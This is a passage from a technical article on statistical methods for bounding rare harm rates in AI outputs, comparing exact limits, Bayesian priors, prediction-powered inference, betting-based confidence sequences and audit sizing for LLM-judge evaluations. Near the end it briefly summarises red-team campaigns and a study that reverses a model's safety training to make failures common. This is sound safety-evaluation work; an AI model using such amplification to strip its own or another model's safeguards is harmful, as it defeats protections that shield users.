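The bootstrap does little better with a single positive. If a random audit of 1,000 contains one, nearly all resamples contain between zero and three copies of it, so the 95% bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0.3%, while the exact interval extends to 0.56%.

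The methods below take the width of the interval from something other than the variation in the sample.

### Exact limits for each stratum

The binomial distribution gives an exact limit for a stratum even when the audit finds no positives there. The evaluator can compute one limit for the flagged outputs and one for the unflagged outputs, weight each by its stratum's share of the population, and add them. Either limit could be wrong, so the evaluator divides the permitted 5% error between them. With 2.5% each, at most 12.5% of flagged outputs and 0.479% of unflagged outputs are harmful, and the combined limit is

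$$0.01089 \times 12.5\% + 0.98911 \times 0.479\% = 0.136\% + 0.474\% = 0.61\%.$$

The true rate can exceed this sum only if at least one of the two limits fails, which happens in at most 5% of audits however bad the judge is. But 0.61% is disappointing, because the guided audit found 19 positives and a random audit of 1,000 with only one positive gives a tighter upper limit of 0.47%.

Part of the excess comes from adding the worst cases for the two strata, as if the audit had been unlucky in both at once. Splitting the permitted error unequally reduces this excess. Nearly all the uncertainty is about unflagged outputs, so allowing a 4.7% error rate for them and only 0.3% for flagged outputs lowers the limit to 0.55%.

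Testing the total directly does better. For each possible pair of stratum rates, the evaluator calculates how often an audit would give an estimate as low as the observed 0.089%. One unflagged positive would add 0.129 percentage points by itself, so only audits with no unflagged positives and at most 19 flagged ones qualify. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the harm rates among flagged and unflagged outputs, the chance of such an audit is

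$$(1-p_0)^{768} \times P(\text{at most 19 positives in 232} \mid p_1).$$

The upper limit is the highest total harm rate, over all pairs, for which this chance is at least 5%. In the example, the limit is 0.44%.

This limit can never fall below 0.385%, because even 768 clean labels cannot rule out rates lower than that. It is therefore at least as high as the true rate in every possible audit of both the example population and the high-miss population. The normal interval contains the true rate in 88% and 54% of audits, respectively.

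Guiding the audit with the judge lowers the exact limit by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, from an average of about 0.47% over repeated random audits of the example population. The variance of the estimate fell to about a sixth, but that calculation used the true rate of missed harm, which the evaluator doesn't know. An exact limit has to allow for every rate of missed harm consistent with the 768 labels.

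The guided audit improves the lower limit much more than the upper one. Its 19 positives among 232 flagged outputs show that there is substantial harm, however much the judge misses. The two-sided 95% interval, with its upper end taken from the test of the total, runs from 0.05% to 0.53%, compared with 0.003% to 0.56% for a random audit with one positive.

### Samples without errors in financial auditing

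Financial auditors met the same problem decades earlier. To check a company's accounts, an auditor compares the recorded and correct amounts for a sample of invoices. The difference estimator multiplies the average correction by the number of invoices in the accounts and adds the result to the company's recorded total. Prediction-powered inference has the same form, with the judge's labels in place of the company's records.

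Most recorded amounts are correct, so a sample of 200 invoices may well contain no errors. The estimator then returns the recorded total, with a standard error of zero. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the invoices could still be wrong.

This difficulty surfaced in the late 1950s, when the American accountant Kenneth Stringer was working on sampling methods for audits. *Behavior of major statistical estimators in sampling accounting populations* (American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, 1975) is an empirical study of how the usual estimators perform on accounting data. A panel of the US National Research Council surveyed the available methods in *Statistical Models and Analysis in Auditing* (1989) and described the data as "nonstandard mixtures", in which a large share of the values are exactly zero and the rest vary in size. The differences between human and judge labels are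 distributed the same way.

Stringer's own answer builds the limit from exact binomial limits instead of the variation in the sample. The auditor samples individual dollars, so that large invoices are more likely to be checked, and records the share of each sampled invoice's amount that is wrong. Let these shares, called taints, be $t_1 \ge t_2 \ge \dots \ge t_m$ for the $m$ errors found among $n$ sampled dollars. The Stringer bound on the share of all dollars in error is

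$$u_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} (u_j - u_{j-1})\,t_j,$$

where $u_j$ is the exact upper limit for $j$ positives in $n$. The term $u_0$ remains when the sample contains no errors, so the bound never shrinks to a point. If every error is total, all the taints are 1 and the sum reduces to the ordinary exact limit, $u_m$.

The guided audit fits this scheme if we treat it as 1,000 draws with unequal chances. A harmful unflagged output stands for 1,288 outputs and counts in full. A harmful flagged one stands for 47, which gives it a taint of 0.036. The exact limits for 0 and 19 positives in 1,000 are 0.299% and 2.78%, so the bound is

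$$1.288 \times \left[0.299\% + 0.036 \times (2.78\% - 0.299\%)\right] = 0.50\%.$$

The factor is 1.288 because each label on an unflagged output represents 1,288 outputs, compared with 1,000 in a random audit. The result lies between the 0.61% from splitting the error equally and the 0.44% from testing the total. The Stringer bound is easier to compute than the test of the total and handles many different weights, but confidence in its coverage comes more from simulations than from a general proof.

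### How far the prior decides the answer

When there are no positives, the width of a Bayesian interval depends heavily on the prior. The usual prior for a proportion is a Beta distribution, because updating it takes only addition. A Beta$(a, b)$ prior becomes Beta$(a+k,\ b+n-k)$ after $k$ positives in $n$ labels.

The choice of prior hardly matters for the flagged stratum, which has 19 positives, but it is decisive for the unflagged stratum, which has none. The next table compares three evaluators who use different priors for unflagged outputs: a uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior, and a prior based on experience. The third evaluator has read about 10,000 unflagged outputs in earlier audits and found no harm, which turns a uniform prior into Beta(1, 10,000). All three use the Jeffreys prior for flagged outputs.

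| Prior for unflagged outputs | Limit on missed harms before the audit | Limit on missed harms after 768 clean labels | Limit on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 940,000 | 3,850 | 0.48% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 983,000 | 2,470 | 0.34% |
| Past audits, Beta(1, 10,000) | 296 | 275 | 0.14% |

All three evaluators saw the same labels, yet their limits on missed harm differ by a factor of 14. With the prior from past audits, the new labels lower the limit only slightly, from 296 missed harms to 275.

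If the past audits still apply, the limit of 0.14% is an improvement. But if the judge has got worse since then and now misses 1,000 harmful outputs, as in the high-miss population, the limit is too low and the current audit is unlikely to correct it. Even if people found two missed harms among the 768, which would suggest a rate of 0.26%, the limit would rise only to 0.16%. An evaluator who trusts old labels less can count each one as a tenth of a new one, which raises the limit after a clean audit from 275 missed harms to about 1,680.

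The Jeffreys limit of 0.34% is lower than the exact limit of 0.44%, but it also has lower coverage. If 0.3% of unflagged outputs were harmful, about one audit in ten would find none of them. The Jeffreys limit would then be below the true rate, so its coverage in that population is about 90%.

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* combines priors with a judge's labels. The method treats each unknown quantity as a random variable, draws 10,000 values of each from its posterior distribution, calculates the estimate for every draw, and takes the interval from the sorted results. This lets an evaluator design new estimates without deriving a variance formula for each.

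Using a Bayesian method does not by itself fix the intervals, though. For the ordinary PPI estimate, the method's posterior is a normal distribution with the sample's own variance, and the paper reports intervals "virtually identical" to the classical ones. If the judge and the readers never disagreed in an audit, the correction would therefore still be exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

The paper's chain rule estimates, designed for judges that give discrete answers, suit rare harm better. For a yes/no flag, they rest on the identity

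$$\theta = q\,P(Y=1 \mid J=1) + (1-q)\,P(Y=1 \mid J=0).$$

Each proportion in the chain rule estimate can have its own Jeffreys prior. In a random audit of 1,000 with ten false flags and no positives, PPI++ gives an interval that is just the single point 0%. The chain rule estimate has an upper limit of 0.29%, very close to the exact limit of 0.30%.

This agreement depends on having only two groups. The Jeffreys prior acts like half an imaginary positive in each group, so even if it looks neutral within each one, its total effect grows with the number of groups. If the evaluator divided the outputs into ten equal groups by the judge's score and used a Jeffreys prior in each, an audit of 1,000 outputs with no positives would give an average estimate of about 0.5%, five times the true rate.

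*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* also describes the normal interval for proportions as conservative, meaning too wide. For rare harm the interval is too narrow, with 63% coverage in the example. The paper does use Clopper–Pearson as its classical comparison because the normal interval has trouble near 0% and 100%. The paper's introductory example has a true rate of 73.3%, where these problems don't arise.

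### Borrowing from other kinds of harm

Evaluators usually measure many kinds of harm with the same judge, and labels for common harms could help estimate the rate of a rare one. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation* uses labels from other tasks to recalibrate the judge's scores, then corrects each task's estimate with that task's own labels. Because of this correction, a poor recalibration makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In a case study on language models' answers about the 2024 US presidential election, using other tasks' labels substantially narrowed the intervals when labels were scarce.

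The paper proves that improving on well-tuned PPI++ requires a nonlinear relationship between the judge's score and the truth. A yes/no flag has only two values, so any recalibration of it is linear. Recalibrating the example judge's flags therefore can't beat the 7% variance reduction that PPI++ achieves at best. Borrowing could still provide a sensible weight for the flags when the audit has too few positives to estimate one.

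A judge with graded scores could help more, since calibrated scores could remove 37% of the variance in the earlier example. But the usual interval would still be too narrow if the audit found no positives.

PPI removes all of the judge's estimated bias, which adds a lot of noise when the audit is small. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large the biases typically are across many tasks, and uses that to make the correction for each task less noisy.

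Suppose the biases across tasks follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $A$. If one task's audit estimates the bias as $\hat b$ with variance $\tau^2$, the method subtracts

$$\mu + \frac{A}{A+\tau^2}\,(\hat b - \mu)$$

from the judge's raw rate. If biases differ greatly between tasks, $A$ is large and the method behaves like PPI. If they are nearly equal, it mostly uses the average from the other tasks.

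Suppose the judge overstates the rates of 19 other rare harms by an average of one percentage point, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across harms. For the example harm, a random audit with ten false flags and no missed harm gives an estimate of 0.09%, with a 95% interval from −0.10% to 0.28%. This interval is less than a third as wide as the PPI interval, and about as good as human labels alone.

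Now suppose the judge is worse at this particular harm, with a false positive rate of 1.5%. The raw rate is 1.59%, and the audit contains 15 false flags. PPI still estimates 0.09%. The borrowing method gives the audit's evidence a weight of only 6%, so its estimate of the judge's bias stays close to the usual one percentage point. Its interval runs from 0.37% to 0.75%, which excludes the true rate of 0.1%.

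The judge's bias can differ between rare and common harms even if its error rates are the same for all of them, because the bias, $f(1-\theta) - (1-s)\theta$, depends on the harm rate. For the example judge, it is +0.99 points at a harm rate of 0.1%, +0.45 points at 5% and −1.2 points at 20%. Ling and colleagues assume that the distribution of biases doesn't depend on the true rates, so an evaluator estimating the rate of a rare harm should borrow information only from other rare harms.

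Their coverage guarantee also averages over tasks. If the intervals always contained the true rate for 19 kinds of harm and never for the twentieth, average coverage would still be 95%, and the twentieth could easily be the rare harm that prompted the evaluation.

The method also treats $\tau^2$ as known and positive. Ling and colleagues estimate $\tau^2$ in their experiments on prediction-powered inference and use PPI++ as the unbiased estimate. When an audit finds no positives, PPI++ collapses to a single point at zero, so the method would treat that zero as almost exact.

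Evaluators could also borrow information about missed harm directly. Suppose people check the 768 unflagged outputs for 20 kinds of harm and find five missed harms, none of the rare kind. A Beta prior with first parameter 1 and a mean equal to the average rate across the 20 kinds would give an upper limit of about 770 missed harms of the rare kind, compared with 3,850 under the uniform prior. But if the judge is unusually bad at detecting the rare kind and misses 1,000 cases, the limit calculated this way would be too low in 46% of audits.

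Ling and colleagues mention earlier results showing that data from a single task can't be used to bound the bias in a way that shortens the interval. The information needed to do that has to come from other tasks or outside sources, and someone has to argue that it applies.

### Stopping when the interval looks good enough

All the limits so far assume that the evaluator fixes the number of labels in advance, but people often look at the result and then decide whether to read more. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that the harm rate is below 0.3%. After 1,000 labels with no positives, the exact limit is low enough. If there is a positive, the evaluator keeps reading to about 1,580 labels, where the audit can pass with one positive, then if necessary to about 2,100, where it can pass with two, and 2,590, where it can pass with three. If the true rate is exactly 0.3%, each check alone has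 a 5% chance of passing, but the chance of passing at least one of the four is about 11%.

A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It gives an interval after each label, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true rate. The evaluator can therefore stop at any point, for any reason, and report the latest interval.

The construction works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with \$1 and bets against one candidate harm rate, say 0.5%. Before each label, the gambler stakes some money on the output being harmless, at odds that would be fair if the rate were 0.5%. If the candidate is correct, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching \$20 is at most 5%. The evaluator therefore rejects the candidate if the money reaches \$20. A separate gambler bets against each candidate rate, and the interval contains the rates not yet rejected.

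In a random audit, each label multiplies the gambler's money by $1 + \lambda(\theta - Y)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the gambler stakes everything each time, 1,000 clean labels give a limit of 0.30%, the same as the exact limit for a fixed audit. But the first positive bankrupts the gambler, who can then never reject a high rate. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the limit is 0.60% after a clean audit and 0.74% after one positive, compared with exact limits of 0.30% and 0.47% for a fixed audit. Being able to stop at any time raises the limit most when the evaluator must also prepare for positives.

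Ameur and colleagues extend the bets to audits with unequal chances of selection. For each output in turn, the gambler bets on

$$W(\theta) = \hat m - \theta + \frac{R}{\varphi}\,(Y - \hat m),$$

where $\hat m$ is a model's prediction of the label, $\varphi$ is the chance that people read the output, and $R$ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. If $\theta$ is the true rate, $W$ averages zero, however bad the model is. Both $\hat m$ and $\varphi$ may depend on earlier labels but not on the current one.

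The bets must stay below the lowest chance of selection, which is 0.078% in the guided audit. Otherwise, one heavily weighted positive could lose the gambler more money than they have. If we set every prediction $\hat m$ to zero and bet almost the maximum against high rates, the typical audit gives a limit of 0.48%. Ameur and colleagues also put half the money on bets against low rates, which raises the limit to 0.57%. A single unflagged positive would wipe out nearly all the money bet against high rates. A practical version would spread the money over several bet sizes, which would raise the limit when no such positive appears.

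The guarantee also requires every new output to have the same expected harm rate given the earlier ones. Ameur and colleagues list cases that violate this condition, including clustered tasks, updates to the system under test, and sampling without replacement from a small benchmark. A month of live traffic would also violate it if harm spread from one user to others.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same betting principle but also learns during the audit which outputs people should read. The procedure samples outputs at random until it has 30 labels. It then trains a model on the labels so far and gives each new output a chance of selection proportional to how much human labels seem to vary for similar outputs, with a fixed minimum chance. Before each bet, it also learns how best to combine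 the human labels with the judges' scores.

In 500 simulated streams of 10,000 items, the confidence sequences kept at least 95% coverage at every point. They needed 620 human labels on average to reach an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with 734 for active sampling and 880 for PPI with uniform sampling. A test on real data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, estimated how often a DeepSeek model agreed with human preferences. The method needed about 870 labels for the same width, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative.

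In a simulation, having people label the items on which three judges disagreed most was markedly worse than having them label a random sample. Disagreement between these judges was a poor guide to where human labels varied.

The true rates in these tests were 50%, 52%, 55% and 62%. The narrowest confidence sequence on real data was about 4.4 percentage points wide, which is 44 times the 0.1% harm rate in the example population. The software checks candidate rates only every 0.25 points, so it would need a finer grid to distinguish 0.1% from zero.

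The sampling plan would need to change as well. In the main experiments, people read about 20% of the items, and every item had at least a 5% chance of selection. For a million outputs, that minimum alone would require 50,000 labels. The first 30 random labels would contain no positives 97% of the time. A model trained on only negatives would predict no harm and no variation anywhere, so every output would get the minimum chance of selection, and the audit would keep sampling at random until it found a positive.

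Gao and colleagues also tested a shared blind spot by making all the judges misleading on about 8% of the items, and coverage held. Even at the minimum chance of selection, people would read about 40 of those roughly 800 items. In the example audit, people read on average 0.08 of the 100 harms the judge missed. This difference affects the width of the intervals but not the validity of the bets. Gao and colleagues note that a condition in their theory of efficiency is hardest to meet when human labels vary little, as they do for rare harm.

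### What each method returns

The limits in the table are for the typical guided audit, with 19 positives in 232 flagged outputs and none in 768 unflagged ones. The exception is the row for empirical Bayes rebiasing, which uses the random audit with ten false flags.

| Method | Main assumptions | 95% upper limit | Behaviour when positives are absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or bootstrap | Enough positives in every stratum | 0.12% | A stratum without positives adds no uncertainty |
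| Exact limits, error split equally | Random draws within strata | 0.61% | Holds, but is wide |
| Exact test of the total | Random draws within strata | 0.44% | Holds, and never falls below 0.385% |
| Stringer bound | Known, unequal chances of selection; coverage supported mainly by simulation | 0.50% | Keeps a minimum width, as the exact limits do |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | Prior is reasonable for missed harm | 0.34% | Prior sets much of the limit; coverage can fall to about 90% |
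| Bayesian, past audits | Judge and traffic have not changed | 0.14% | Prior sets nearly all of the limit |
| Empirical Bayes rebiasing | Biases resemble those for other harms; errors are roughly normal | 0.25% | Can treat an estimate of zero as almost exact |
| Betting, largest bets against high rates | Stable harm rate; known minimum chance of selection | 0.48% | Holds at any stopping time, but one unflagged positive ruins the bets |

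## Audit size and the lowest rate it can detect

How many outputs people must read depends on what the audit is for. It may have to find at least one harmful output, estimate the harm rate to within some relative error, show that the rate is below a threshold, or detect a change between two versions of a system. For the example population, the four goals need very different numbers of labels:

| Goal | Random audit | Audit guided by the judge |
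|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one harmful output | 3,000 | 35 |
| Estimate the rate to within ±20% | 96,000 | 16,000 |
| Show that the rate is below 0.2% | 8,500 | 3,350 |
| Detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 per version | 3,900 per version |

### Finding a case and estimating the rate

The judge helps most when the goal is only to find one harmful output. One flagged output in twelve is harmful, so a sample of 35 has only a 5% chance of containing none. If people labeled 1,000 flagged outputs, they would probably find a harmful one even if the overall harm rate were 0.0033%. In a random audit of the same size, the rate would have to be 0.3% to give the same chance. Such a search can prove that harm exists, but it can't measure how common it is.

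To estimate the rate to within a relative margin $r$, a guided audit with the best division of labels needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96}{r}\right)^2 \frac{(W_1\sigma_1 + W_0\sigma_0)^2}{\theta^2}$$

labels, where $W$ is each stratum's share of the outputs and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its labels, as before. For ±20% in the example, this gives about 16,000, a sixth of the random audit.

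That figure is too optimistic. About 12,400 of the labels would go to unflagged outputs, where people would find 1.25 missed harms on average, and none in 29% of audits. With so few missed harms found, the normal interval would again be too narrow. Finding ten would take 99,000 labels on unflagged outputs, about as many as the whole random audit. The guided audit needs fewer labels than the random audit only if the evaluator assumes something about the judge's misses.

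### Showing that the rate is below a threshold

Let $t$ be the threshold and $c$ the flagged contribution, meaning the share of all outputs that are both flagged and harmful. If people read $n_0$ unflagged outputs and find no harm, the rule of three says that at most about $3/n_0$ of the unflagged outputs are harmful. The total harm rate is then at most $c + 3W_0/n_0$, which is below the threshold if

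$$n_0 > \frac{3W_0}{t-c}.$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.09%. For a threshold of 0.2%, the formula gives $3 \times 0.989/0.0011$, or about 2,700 unflagged labels. A random audit of 7,000 that finds the expected seven positives has an upper limit of 0.19%, which is also below the threshold.

The guided audit passes more often, though. Its 2,700 unflagged outputs contain no missed harm 76% of the time, while the random audit finds seven or fewer positives only 60% of the time. To match the guided audit's pass rate, the random audit needs about 8,500 labels and can then allow up to ten positives.

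The 2,700 labels are enough only if the evaluator knows how much the flagged outputs contribute to the harm rate. Having people read all 10,890 flagged outputs would take more labeling than the random audit, but reading a sample would take less. Suppose the evaluator decides in advance that the system passes if people find no harmful outputs among 2,850 unflagged ones and at most 52 among 500 flagged ones. A system with a harm rate of 0.2% or more would then pass less than 5% of the time, however its harm was split between flagged and unflagged outputs. The example population would pass 72% of the time.

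The next table repeats the calculation for two other thresholds, using the same judge and a true rate of half each threshold. The designs in the last column pass 72% or 73% of the time, and the others pass about 76% of the time.

| Threshold | True rate | Precision | Random audit | Unflagged labels if flagged contribution is known | Full guided audit (flagged + unflagged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
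| 1% | 0.5% | 31% | 1,700 | 540 | 135 + 580 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.3% | 8,500 | 2,700 | 500 + 2,850 |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.9% | 85,000 | 27,000 | 4,600 + 28,500 |

The judge cuts the number of labels by about 60% in each row. It saves the most labels, about 52,000, at the lowest threshold, but the remaining 33,000 are still more than most evaluators can afford.

The saving disappears when the threshold $t$ is far above the true rate. To show that the example population is below 1%, a random audit needs only 299 clean labels and passes 74% of the time. The guided audit needs 326 labels on unflagged items, plus its labels on flagged ones. It would pass more often, but no judge can reduce the number of labels much below $3/t$, because ruling out missed harm alone takes that many clean labels.

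A less sensitive judge also saves less labeling. With 50% sensitivity, the flagged contribution falls to 0.05% and the formula requires only about 2,000 unflagged labels. But the judge misses 500 harmful outputs, and the sample has only a 37% chance of containing none of them. For the system to pass about three times in four, the evaluator would have to allow three missed harms and read about 5,100 unflagged outputs. If the flagged contribution alone reaches the threshold, the system fails no matter how many unflagged outputs people read.

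### MLCommons' 0.1% grade

MLCommons still reserves "Excellent", the top grade in its AILuminate safety benchmark, for systems with fewer than 0.1% violating responses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) requires a rate of at most 0.1% in jailbreak tests. The 0.1% cut-off is the only absolute threshold on the scale, because the lower grades compare a system with a reference system.

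The jailbreak benchmark has 264 seed prompts, which each system also answers without any attack as a baseline. One violation in 264 is 0.38%, which is above the 0.1% cut-off for the top baseline grade, so a system earns that grade only if it has no violations. Zero violations in 264 prompts gives an upper limit of 1.1% on the true rate, eleven times the cut-off, and a system with a true rate of 0.5% would have a 27% chance of that result.

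The labels also come from an automated evaluator with a published false positive rate of 37.9%. That rate can't have held for the baseline responses, because the evaluator labelled only 11.08% of them unsafe. Maple and colleagues calibrated it on 859 human-labelled responses to just 15 seed prompts, and those responses may differ from the ones it later graded. Even a false positive rate of 0.3% would keep about 55% of systems that never produced a violating response from getting the top baseline grade.

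If people labelled 3,000 randomly chosen responses and found no violations, that would show with 95% confidence that a system's violation rate is below 0.1%. MLCommons has 12,000 private prompts for its official safety test. If people labelled one response to each, the system could have up to six violations and still meet this standard, assuming the prompts behave like independent draws. A system with a true rate of 0.05% would pass 61% of the time. With the example judge, a guided audit of about 6,700 labels would pass the same system 72% of the time.

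### Detecting a change

To compare two versions of a system, the evaluator needs a difference that stands out from the sampling error in both audits. For a random audit of each version, an 80% chance of detecting a change from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ at the usual 5% significance level takes about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2(\theta_1+\theta_2)}{(\theta_2-\theta_1)^2}$$

labels per version, or 23,500 for a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. Guided audits need about 3,900 each on paper. But each would contain less than one missed harm on average, so the comparison would rest almost entirely on flagged outputs.

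An evaluator who accepts this could compare only the harm that the judge catches between versions. Labeling about 260 flagged outputs per version would be enough to detect the doubling if the judge's sensitivity is the same for both. If the new version's harmful outputs were subtler and sensitivity fell from 90% to 45%, the rate of flagged harm would stay at 0.09% while total harm doubled.

For a metric that runs every day, Dobi and colleagues compare two seven-day averages. Each average has a seventh of the variance of a single day, so the difference between them has two sevenths. With the same significance level and power, the smallest detectable change, as a share of the rate, is

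$$\frac{1.96+0.84}{1.96}\sqrt{\frac{2}{7}}\;\frac{h}{\theta} \approx 0.76\,\frac{h}{\theta},$$

where $h$ is the half-width of one day's 95% interval. In three policy areas at Pinterest, typical budgets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 labels a day can detect changes of 5.0%, 6.0% and 6.5%. The smallest budget detects the smallest change because the areas differ in how common violations are and how well the risk model finds them. By the formula, these figures correspond to a simple random sample with roughly 530 to 900 positives a day. They are practical only because a language model does the labelling.

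With 1,000 human labels a week and guided audits of the example population, a team comparing one week with the next could detect a rise of about 160% or more. Pooling four weeks on each side lowers the smallest detectable rise to about 80%, and pooling 13 weeks lowers it to about 45%, because it shrinks only with the square root of the number of weeks. The formula assumes the same variance before and after the change, so it understates the smallest detectable rise when that rise is large.

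### What pooling assumes

The $\sqrt{2/7}$ in Pinterest's formula requires the errors on different days to be independent. Changes in what people post, in the policy or in the labelling model can push several days in the same direction. If $\rho_\ell$ is the correlation between estimates $\ell$ days apart, the variance of the weekly average grows by a factor of

$$1 + 2\sum_{\ell=1}^{6}\left(1-\frac{\ell}{7}\right)\rho_\ell.$$

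If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.5 and halves with each further day, the factor is 2.4, and the smallest detectable change rises from 6% to 9.4%. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat their formula as a best case and check it against past fluctuations. In many of their policy areas, labelling quality and shifts in topic cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling does, and a larger sample can't reduce the variation from either.

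Pooling also hides short episodes. If harm triples for one week and then returns to normal, the four-week average rises by only 50%.

Pooling labels across weeks can considerably reduce the upper limit on missed harm. The limit is 3,850 missed harms per million outputs with one week's 768 clean unflagged labels, and about 960 with four such weeks. The 960 figure applies to the average over the four weeks. If engineers replaced the judge at the start of the fourth week, three quarters of the labels were collected under the old judge, and the limit for the new one is still 3,850. The evaluator should restart the pool whenever the judge or the system changes, or at least show that the old labels still apply.

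### Auditing outputs or calibrating the judge

Human labels can measure harm directly, or they can measure the judge's errors so that its count can stand in for human labels. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out which use of the budget is better. They compare a random audit with the Rogan–Gladen correction at equal precision, and allow the correction as many judge labels as it needs. The number of labels for the random audit, divided by the number for calibration, is

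$$\eta = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(s-f)^2}{\left[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)} + (1-\theta)\sqrt{f(1-f)}\right]^2}.$$

Calibrating the judge takes fewer labels than counting positives if $\eta$ is above 1. In the example, $\eta$ is 0.08, so calibration takes over 12 times as many labels.

The formula also assumes that the evaluator can choose how many harmful and harmless outputs to label. For the example judge, the best ratio is one harmful output to about 330 harmless ones. A calibration set of 1,000 would then contain three harmful outputs, and people would have to read about 3,000 random outputs to find them. Choi and colleagues do not count this reading, so calibration does even worse in practice.

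In the experiments, language models judged whether other models had answered benchmark questions correctly. Only six of the 56 judge-model pairs on MMLU-Pro had an $\eta$ above 1, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. The highest $\eta$ was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its $\eta$ was 0.25.

Judge labels cost money too. For the six favourable pairings, calibration became cheaper overall once the price of a human label passed a threshold, which ranged from \$0.09 to \$21.55 depending on the pairing. When $\eta$ is below 1, as in the example, calibration isn't worthwhile at any price of human labels. The comparison doesn't cover using the judge to choose which items people read, so it doesn't count against that use.

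Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from the number of human labels a study would need without a judge, $n^*$, and asks how many the judge can replace. The estimator is close to tuned prediction-powered inference. If the judge's label explains a share $R^2$ of the variance in human labels, the human labels needed fall towards a floor of

$$n^*(1-R^2)$$

as the judge labels more outputs. With $n^* = 200$ and an $R^2$ of 0.70, 65 human labels are enough if the judge labels 2,000 outputs.

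The example judge has an $R^2$ of only 0.07, so it reduces the number of labels needed for a ±20% margin from 96,000 to about 89,000. Kim warns that an unrepresentative pilot can overstate $R^2$ and leave the study with too few human labels. When harm is rare, this error can be large. On a pilot set that is half harmful, the same judge has an $R^2$ of 0.80. The formula would then give about 19,000 labels, and the true margin would be ±43%.

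Kim also suggests reading more outputs in strata where the judge predicts human labels poorly. That rule assumes that human labels vary equally in every stratum. In the example, their variance is about 750 times as high among flagged outputs as among unflagged ones, so Neyman allocation is the better choice.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, include the price of each judge label and let the evaluator decide how many outputs to judge at all. If people read a fixed share of outputs at random, the judge is worth using only when its mean squared error is below

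$$\frac{c_h}{c_h+c_g}\,\theta(1-\theta),$$

where $c_h$ and $c_g$ are the costs of a human label and a judge label. The example judge disagrees with people on 1.009% of outputs, ten times the variance of the human labels. The best policy is then to drop the judge and have people label everything in the sample.

Replacing each flag with the calibrated probability of harm makes the judge useful, but only slightly if people still read outputs at random. When a judge label costs a thousandth as much as a human label, the best policy with a fixed reading rate is for people to read one in nine judged outputs, which saves about 6% of the budget. If the reading rate can depend on the flag, the best policy is to read every flagged output and about one in 27 unflagged outputs. This saves about 83%, nearly all of it from choosing which outputs people read.

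These policies assume that the evaluator already knows the harm rate and the judge's errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate them either from comparisons of other models or from an initial set of 200 labels by the more expensive rater. In their test of how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, the expensive rater was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rather than a person, and a smaller model served as the cheap judge. With estimates from other comparisons, their active policy reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have needed. The gains were smaller with estimates from the initial 200 labels. In the example population, 200 random labels would contain no positives 82% of the time. The estimated variance would then be zero, and the rule would wrongly discard the judge.

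Setting aside a separate calibration budget therefore makes little sense when harm is rare. People should instead label a guided random sample of the outputs being evaluated, and the evaluator can use the same labels to check the judge.

### When no affordable audit is large enough

For the rarest harms, even 100,000 labels may not be enough. Kaur calculates that finding no harms in 100,000 prompts shifts the odds between a harm rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that evaluators should then stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

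Auditors who find no harmful outputs can still report an upper limit on the harm rate, along with how many outputs people read and how they chose them. If 10,000 randomly sampled outputs are all labeled harmless, the auditors can report a rate "below 0.03%" for the traffic they sampled. Reporting "no harm found" may lead readers to assume the rate is zero.

They can also test under conditions that make harm common. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign is then as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts would be if risky models had a harm rate of 0.1% and acceptable ones 0.05%. But the strength of this evidence depends on the campaign's two success rates, which are hard to know, and a campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence.

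Extrapolation produces an estimate of the rate itself. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) reversed the effect of safety training until failures were common, then extrapolated back to rates of about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled outputs. The method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps the slope measured under amplification all the way back to normal conditions.
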